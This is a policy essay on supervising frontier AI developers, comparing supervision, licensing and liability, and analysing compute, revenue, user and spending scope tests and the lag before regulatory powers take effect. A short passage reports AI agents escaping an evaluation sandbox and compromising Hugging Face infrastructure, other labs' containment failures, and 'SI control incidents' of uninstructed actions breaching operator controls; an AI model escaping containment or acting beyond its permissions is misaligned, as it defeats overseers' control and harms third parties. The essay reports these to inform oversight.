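# Supervisory authority over frontier AI developers: whether regulatory powers can keep pace with firms' growth

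## What supervision is and why its timing matters

Supervision is a form of government oversight in which public officials may obtain a company's non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work this way. In the past few years, legal scholars and policy researchers have proposed supervising frontier AI developers, the small group of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable AI systems. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that impose duties on these companies and give officials some information about what happens inside them.

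AI companies grow faster than most legislatures and agencies. A power to inspect or stop a developer does little to protect people from a dangerous model if it takes effect two years after the model is released, or if no one in government can understand the documents the developer hands over.

### Information, discretion and the alternatives

The definition above follows Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of his longer 2025 law article. Its first element is the power to gather information outside the normal course of an investigation. Without first suspecting wrongdoing, supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more data when something puzzles them. The second element is discretion. A supervisor who learns something worrying may offer informal guidance, require a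 change of practice, delay a product launch or start formal enforcement. The two elements depend on each other, because officials must use discretion to choose what information to request, and they would have little bargaining power if they could never act on what they found.

Governments more often control companies through fixed rules. A legislature or agency writes down what firms must do and punishes those that don't. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 researchers, some of them from the AI companies themselves, list the usual penalties: public naming, fines and exclusion from the market. All of these follow a breach. The method also requires the rule-writer to know in advance which practices are dangerous and how to measure them, and for frontier AI much of that knowledge is still in draft. As late as November 2026 the US standards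 institute NIST was asking for public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use, and "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from the system.)

Under licensing, the government decides whether to allow an activity before it begins. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks all need permission to operate. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. They note that the United States already requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, where the research itself is hazardous. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. A licence gives strong control at one moment, but somebody still has to watch what the company does afterwards, so in practice licensing and supervision overlap. Wills's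 scheme would be based on a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

Liability leaves it to the courts to act after somebody has suffered harm. Charlie Bullock (2026), a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create. It combines compulsory insurance, punitive damages and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for certain harms. One advantage of this approach is that officials need not understand the technology. It is weaker for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns. Wills also doubts that liability can deal well with society-wide risks, such as the use of a model to develop weapons.

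### Frontier developers and the risks before release

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. The word "could" extends the definition to models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. They admit that their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and suggest training compute as a first way to identify the models that matter.

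Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers can calculate this figure before training begins, which makes it convenient for regulators. But compute is only an input, and better data or algorithms can produce the same ability with less of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes cover large developers instead of particular models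 or uses. Supervision suits that approach because examiners get to know a company over years.

Product law usually imposes duties when a product goes on sale, but frontier AI can pose risks earlier. Dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly during training, and a thief can steal a model that its developer has never released. Risks also come from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be riskier than public use. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Companies also use their best models to build the next ones, so choices that no outsider sees affect the models the public later receives.

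*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". The California and New York laws now both address internal use, though Kwon and Casper complain that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The risk from internal deployment has also become less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during an evaluation and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that by late August Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious containment failures.

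US agencies responded in October with ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents in training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the document's central new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. The computer system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

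### The case for supervision, and its costs

Wills argues for supervision because companies understand their systems better than any official does, the systems change quickly, and the most serious risks remain speculative. Detailed rules written under those conditions will probably be wrong or soon out of date, while doing nothing leaves the government uninformed. Supervision allows the government to monitor companies first and tighten requirements later. Wills says governments already supervise aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drug safety and environmental protection, which also involve complex technology, potential for serious harm, continuing change, and firms that know more than their regulators.

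He sets out how a regime for AI might develop. Developers would first file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors would follow up on anything unusual and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Because the response can be mild, a minor concern need not become a legal dispute, and companies that volunteer information can hope for less intrusive supervision. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a US proposal from August, describes a similar system. Developers would undergo government examination, file quarterly disclosures on how far they have automated AI research, and face further examinations where the government saw cause.

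The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the easiest to dispute. Bullock mentions Cary Coglianese's proposal for management-based regulation, which would require companies to act against risk but let them largely choose how. This approach also copes with changing technology, and it gives officials less power. Yet somebody has to judge whether a company's chosen steps are adequate, and it is hard to see how an official could do so without inside information and some discretion.

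Pace matters because supervision must be capable of doing its job. A supervisor who arrives late, or who cannot understand what the company shows her, is not capable of it, and the public then bears the drawbacks of her discretion and gets little in return.

Wills concedes that supervision has five drawbacks. Broad discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, a mild form of capture, particularly where companies pay far better than governments. Companies may struggle to know what compliance means when it depends on an official's judgement. Overzealous supervisors could block useful products. And an agency that holds the companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. Wills thinks none of these drawbacks defeats the case for supervision, but he adds that a great deal depends on how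 the institution is designed and whom it hires. Designing the institution and hiring its staff both take time.

### Continuous and dedicated supervision

Some supervisors check on a firm once a year, while others are there more or less constantly. Dedicated continuous supervision, a more intensive version of Wills's idea, is modeled on the second approach and has two parts.

"Continuous" refers to how often the supervisor receives information. In its lightest form, the company frequently reports a few important figures, software checks data for anything unusual, and officials meet routinely with staff from the board down. Occasionally the supervisor adds a deep examination of one subject or an unannounced inquiry. An AI supervisor might review records of a model's outputs, its written reasoning, or the evidence behind the company's safety claims. "Dedicated" means that a team works on only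 one company and learns its technology, habits and key people. The team may or may not work in the company's offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, where the hazards are physical, but an AI supervisor could do much of its work remotely.

The argument for supervising this intensively is that firms can easily game predictable checks and that a fast-moving danger can arise between scheduled ones. Kwon and Casper's reading of the state laws supports the second point. California and New York require quarterly summaries on internal use, but neither law defines which changes to a system require an update between summaries, and a company can change an internal model continuously, without the release dates that customers would expect.

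All this is expensive, and it makes sense only when the stakes are high enough to justify the cost and the firms are few enough for the supervisor to give each one a team. Nuclear power and the largest banks meet both conditions. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest supervision to eight bank holding companies. Frontier AI has even fewer firms, with somewhere between three and six US companies at the frontier, but that may not last because capabilities tend to become cheaper to reproduce. If dozens of firms reached a dangerous level of capability, the government would need tiers, with close attention for some and lighter checks for the rest. AI researchers also lack the agreed measures of risk that nuclear engineers and bankers have, so a supervisor of AI would have to help work out what to measure while already supervising.

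### Who supervises now, and how they can fall behind

Several public bodies already hold parts of this role. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. In the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, tests models before release under voluntary agreements like those described in Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, with partners including Microsoft. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. New York has placed its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.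 Illinois authorities also help oversee large frontier developers, which US state laws define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Whether bodies like these can keep pace depends on the authority lag, the time between when a firm reaches a risky scale and when a supervisor can use its powers over that firm. The lag lasts until the law covers the firm, the powers are in force, and the supervisor has the capacity to use them. Even if a law defines the covered firms perfectly and takes effect immediately, it leaves a three-year gap if the agency needs three years to hire people who understand training runs.

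A firm may be outside the law's scope altogether. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US federal bill, enforcement would begin only when a model is released externally, so a company that kept its most powerful model for its own use would not face enforcement, however dangerous the model was.

A law can also cover a firm before the regulator's powers take effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in December 2025, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Congress is further behind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, with a new Congress due in January.

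A supervisor may have powers in force that it cannot use, and this is the hardest case to see from outside. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that AI governance needs institutions and processes for making and applying rules as well as the rules themselves, and gives the registration of frontier models as one example. Without them, officials may not know where to look. The 2025 federal bill would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Kwon and Casper observe that they would first need to know which company to investigate, and nothing would alert them to a system used only inside a company. The EU AI Office has a similar problem. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to it, yet OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI's *The EU AI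 Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this silence at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

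## Which firms are covered: compute, revenue, users and spending

A scope test is the legal criterion that decides whether a law covers a firm or model. It determines how early a supervisor can act, so a badly chosen test creates an authority lag even when the supervisor's powers are strong. Legislators have tried four measures for AI (training compute, revenue, number of users and development spending), but China's main duty does not depend on any of them.

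California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists factors that the state's Department of Technology must weigh when it recommends new definitions (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). These factors describe a good test of which firms to cover. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. None of the tests below does well on all three.

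| Law | What it measures | Who measures it | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | The developer, then the Commission | Developer notifies within two weeks of reaching the figure, or of knowing that it will |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; for fuller duties, also revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | The developer | Basic duties once training starts; most fuller duties on the 1 January after the year of high revenue |
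| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | The same compute figure; for two higher tiers, revenue and AI spending over 36 months | The developer, every month | Generally 90 days after first reaching a higher tier |
| EU Digital Services Act | More than 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The service, then the Commission | Four months after designation |
| China's generative AI rules | Whether a public service can shape opinion or mobilise people | The provider and the regulator | Around the service's launch |

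### The EU's presumption

The AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if evaluations show that it has these capabilities or if the Commission decides that it does, and the Act presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP of compute has them (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

The developer calculates whether its model meets the compute threshold. Under Article 52 of the Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Since a developer can calculate compute in advance, the two weeks can run out before training has finished. The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may accept or reject that argument.

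The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An annex lists the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users. In principle, this allows the EU to reach a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute. Caputo doubts that this power will matter much in practice. The AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so he expects it to rely on the compute threshold to decide where to look. If he is right, designation will mostly help with companies that the AI Office already watches.

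### Compute and revenue in the American states

The three state laws set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, had used the same number. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold, would need about eight times as much compute to reach the American one.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording, and the wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is very close. Davis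 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

In California, developers that pass the compute test all have a few light duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, have more demanding duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks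 from internal use.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contact people before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This gives officials a list of firms to supervise, though each firm must first recognise that it is covered. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

The revenue test was a concession to smaller companies. In an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute test to avoid overburdening startups. A later committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

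### The delay in a calendar-year test

Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $100 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. California bases its large-developer duties on the previous year's revenue, so they do not apply to the firm until 1 January 2027.

The firm may grow a great deal before its duties begin. If its sales grow smoothly at that tenfold annual pace, they reach a rate of $500 million a year by mid-April 2026, and the total since January reaches $500 million by late September. When the duties begin, sales are running at about $2.6 billion a year, five times the threshold.

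A firm that passes $500 million in December waits a few weeks, while one that passes it in February waits more than ten months. Illinois adds 90 days before a newly large developer must hire an independent auditor, and requires no audits before 2028. Under the rule about affiliates, however, a small laboratory can become a large frontier developer without waiting for another year's accounts if a company with high revenue buys it.

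Federal legislators first copied the states' test and then changed it. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that a discussion draft released on 4 June set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to ArcaMax, a news syndicator, the draft measured revenue over the previous calendar year. Seven weeks later, several of the same representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which used a different method. The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

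The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 compute test but looks back over 36 months, and developers repeat the calculation on the first day of each month. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over those three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The firm in the example would have passed $50 million in late August 2025, so it would have met the bill's revenue condition on 1 September 2025, sixteen months before the states' test covered it. Whether it counted as "large" would then have depended on its spending. The main duties would begin 90 days after a firm first qualified or a year after the bill became law, whichever was later.

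### Great compute and no sales

A revenue threshold, even one calculated monthly, does not cover a laboratory with no revenue. A company could plausibly live on investors' money, train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and use it only for its own research. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then.

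In California, New York and Illinois, this laboratory would be a frontier developer but never a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to produce a safety framework or summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it uses its models only internally. Nor would it have to publish the short public report, which is required only when a developer makes a model available to others. New York's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine this laboratory for hiding an incident.

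The FRONTIER Act would treat it in much the same way. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions to reach a higher tier, so the laboratory could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest one. The $50 million revenue condition averages about $17 million a year, which any firm with a real business can easily meet. It mainly exempts firms that sell almost nothing, some of which may be very well funded.

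The EU's compute presumption applies regardless of revenue, but the AI Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. A laboratory that kept its model to itself would therefore have a good argument that it was not a provider.

New York's original text defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature replaced this test with California's revenue figure. The change gave developers a single rule for both states, but New York lost a test that could cover a laboratory with little revenue. Protecting startups did not require the change, because a startup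 that has spent $100 million on training compute can probably afford to write a safety framework.

### Users and public services

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, measures size by audience. Its top tier covers services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In its notice *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier on 31 August 2026 as a "Very Large Online Search Engine". According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets the law's definition of a search engine because it answers prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the tier's additional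 duties.

The companies count their own users. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, Roblox reported roughly 46.6 million, close enough to the DSA threshold that a slightly different counting method could have changed the result. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is well above the threshold, but it covers only ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that people who use this function are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users. They had argued three years earlier for treating the chatbot as a search engine.

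Even an undisputed threshold can take a long time to have an effect. *ChatGPT čeká přísnější kontrola. EU jej zařadila mezi největší online platformy*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, puts ChatGPT's monthly EU users at around 120 million in September 2025. That was far above the 45 million threshold, but the Commission only designated the service eleven months later, and the extra duties will apply roughly fifteen months after that September.

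A user test suits harms that grow with the audience. The DSA requires the largest services to assess risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and interference with elections. But a user test is a poor guide to the main risks that frontier AI laws address, because a model could help a handful of people make a weapon, and a model deployed only internally has no public users.

China also bases its filing duty on a service's possible influence on the public, but sets no minimum number of users. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. The wording is broad enough to include most general chatbots. The general rules on algorithms give providers ten working days after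 a service starts to file, but in practice the authorities expect providers of generative AI to complete the review before launch.

A small chatbot company can therefore have to file before it has any customers or revenue, and the authority lag for public products is very short. The same measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could train the country's most capable model, use it only internally and have nothing to file under these rules. The test reflects the state's concern with public opinion, and it leaves the same gap as revenue and user tests.

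### How compute tests fail in both directions

A compute threshold avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on a firm having sales or users. Its weakness is that the relation between compute and danger keeps changing.

As chips improve and prices fall, more models exceed any fixed legal threshold for computation. If an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the price of computation halved, the same run would cost $70 million and more companies could afford it.

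*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 per cent intervals). The research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above the EU threshold by the middle of 2025. The forecast therefore implies three to ten times as many within three and a half years, with the number of new models crossing the threshold rising each year.

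These are counts of models, and one company may develop a dozen, so the number of firms will grow more slowly. The burden on the AI Office could still become serious, because the EU has no revenue test to separate the largest firms from the rest. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under this threshold, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. That keeps a supervisor's workload steady, but older models drop out of coverage whether or not they have become less dangerous.

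Compute tests can also miss dangerous models. Caputo's main example is inference-time reasoning, in which a model performs extra computation while it answers a question. A developer could keep training just below 10^26 FLOP and get better results by letting the model work longer on each problem. None of that later computation counts towards the threshold. Writing in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, Caputo thought that growth in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) might be ending. His objection holds even if that prediction is wrong, because two models with equal training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

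Caputo argues that the EU's phrase about "cumulative" training compute may have to be read very broadly to cover the reinforcement learning used in reasoning models. But Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts computation that improves a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The American definitions explicitly include reinforcement learning, so its operations count in both places. However, a simple total treats all operations as equal, even though a modest amount of well-designed reinforcement learning can add more capability than the same number of operations in pretraining.

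Distillation lets a developer train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The first version of New York's act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The amended act drops that clause and relies on the 10^26 figure, so a distilled model could come close to a frontier model in ability and still fall outside the law. The EU could still designate such a model, but state officials have no comparable power because SB 53's final text leaves changes to definitions to the legislature.

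### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation as a response to these failures. They suggest total spending on AI research and development as one possible test. The law would apply to the whole of any company above the threshold, including its research, security and internal use of models. Officials would not need to decide whether a particular training run was covered.

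Proponents of a spending test argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. Weak security may expose every model a developer owns, and a new training method may matter more than the first model that uses it. A spending test also covers a laboratory with no sales, which still has to pay for chips and researchers. The test is also fairly stable, because a company that spends billions of dollars this year will probably do so next year, whereas its models may change every few months.

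The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, defended the bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying it ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and spares smaller innovators. The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the firm accounts for it, so a developer could not lower the total by recording research as a long-term asset.

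But the bill keeps the compute test, so a company's spending counts only if the company has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that spent $15 billion on methods requiring less training compute than that would fall outside every tier. Because of this and the revenue condition, the bill's spending test lacks the main advantages that Ball and Ramakrishnan claim for such a test.

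A test based on AI spending alone could bring carmakers, banks and online retailers under rules that legislators wrote for frontier models, because these firms also spend heavily on AI, mostly for driving, fraud detection or product recommendations. To exclude them, the law must also describe the kind of AI it covers, which brings back the difficulties of defining a model. Spending is also hard to check. A private laboratory publishes no accounts, and a large technology company has some freedom to decide which salaries and data centres count as "AI development".

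A company might also try to stay below the thresholds by dividing its work among several firms. The state laws and the federal bill all have affiliate rules that cover firms under common control. Those rules would not obviously cover independent laboratories that shared research, or a cloud provider that supplied a developer's chips in exchange for a minority stake.

The most serious objection to an entity test is that it exempts small developers by design. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Supporters can fairly reply that a compute threshold would also miss many of these companies, since a small company would probably reach a dangerous capability through a method that needs little compute. This reply is weaker against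 the EU's power of designation, which can apply to a model from a developer of any size.

Falling costs make this objection stronger over time. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more firms. A fixed spending threshold may cover about the same number, but a company just below it can buy more capability every year. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved annually, a developer spending $900 million would after three years get what had once cost $7.2 billion and still be below a $1 billion threshold. A legislature that chooses a spending threshold keeps the number of supervised firms small but has to accept that the firms it leaves out will become more capable.

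## How long it takes for powers to arrive

A developer can meet every condition of a scope test and still go unsupervised for years, because regulatory powers take time to arrive. The delay has five stages: officials notice a problem, a legislature passes a law, a phase-in period runs before the law's duties and penalties apply, the supervisor hires people who can do the work, and the supervisor uses its powers on a company for the first time. Some stages can overlap, since an agency can recruit while it waits for its powers, but any of them can hold up the rest.

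### The legal calendar

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and negotiators agreed on rules for such models in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but GPT-5 does not get this extension because it came out five days too late.

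Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold that the EU later chose. The EU gained the power to penalise the developer of such a model about 41 months after GPT-4's release. The legislature took 17 months, and the phase-in took another 24.

Hiring was still unfinished when the phase-in ended, because the extra enforcement posts the Commission wants depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It is harder to predict when the powers will first be used. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had publicly urged early use of the powers, thought the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

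California took longer to agree on a frontier AI law than to bring it into force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect three months after that, on 1 January 2026. It relied on existing state bodies, which shortened the hiring stage. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incident reports only from January 2027, so outsiders will have to wait longer to learn how those bodies use the reports they receive.

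New York's RAISE Act phases in over about a year, ending on 1 January 2027. Illinois came later, and in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (June 2026), DLA Piper still expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign the state's law "soon". Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, starting in 2028, about a year and a half after the law passed.

In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the UK government's plans for new laws, promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. By September 2026 there was still no frontier AI bill, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* that month did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The UK has not passed the law, but it has already done much of the hiring, since its AI Security Institute has capable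 testers.

China moved fastest, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and bringing the final version into force on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Its regulators could act this quickly because they issued interim measures under existing laws, which required no vote in a legislature, but few democracies would want to give officials that much freedom.

### How much a company grows in the meantime

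A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lag of L months. Over the EU's 24-month lag, it grows 64-fold if the doubling time is four months and about 11-fold if it is seven.

| Law | Phase-in period | Length in months | Growth at a 4-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers | August 2024 to August 2026 | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
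| EU AI Act, older models | August 2024 to August 2027 | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 to January 2027 | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Illinois, audits only | Mid-2026 to January 2028 | About 18 | 23-fold | 6-fold |

If legislators want a quantity to grow no more than fourfold before their powers apply, the same formula limits the phase-in to two doubling times, which is eight months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one. California meets both limits, New York meets only the fourteen-month limit, and the EU meets neither.

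The two doubling times come from work on AI models' "time horizons" by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. If its horizon grew 64-fold, it would complete about half of the tasks that take a person eight working days.

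METR's long-run series, which starts in 2019, gives a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days, which would mean almost 300-fold growth over the EU's phase-in. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. Because these estimates vary so widely, the table is better treated as a guide to scale than as a forecast.

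METR estimates GPT-4's task-completion time horizon at about three and a half minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is a measured rise of more than 270-fold in three years. At the end of that period, the Commission still had no power to impose fines.

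Time horizons don't measure danger or how long a model can work unattended, and a system that fails half the time is unfit for many jobs. METR's tasks are tidier than most office work, with clear goals and answers that a computer can score. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it's unknown how far past that the newest models have gone. The trend is still useful to a supervisor. If a developer's models could do an hour's work when a legislature wrote the law and several days' work when the law takes effect, the tests and reporting forms the legislature had in mind may no longer suit those models.

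Revenue has grown at comparable rates, although the latest figures are unconfirmed. Most are "run rates", which multiply a recent month's sales by 12. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, a doubling time of about seven months. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. Late in September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. That would be a 75 per cent rise in under seven weeks, so the two figures may measure different things. The lower figure implies that revenue has doubled about every seven or eight months in 2026, and the higher one about every five.

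Anthropic's revenue appears to be growing even faster. In a September 2025 funding announcement, the company said its annual revenue run rate had risen from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August. Reuters, relying on one source, reported in August 2026 that this figure had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. If that is correct, the run rate grew about 65-fold in 19 months, doubling roughly every three months. Revenue pays for larger training runs, more lawyers, and salaries that a government can't match, though it is no better a measure of danger than time horizons are.

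### Australia's Medicare breach

Australia shows how the stages unfold in a country with no frontier AI law. In December 2025 its government dropped earlier plans for mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws. It also funded an AI Safety Institute that would only advise and have no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In July 2026 the government changed course and announced mandatory standards for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* forecasts legislation in early 2027. Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

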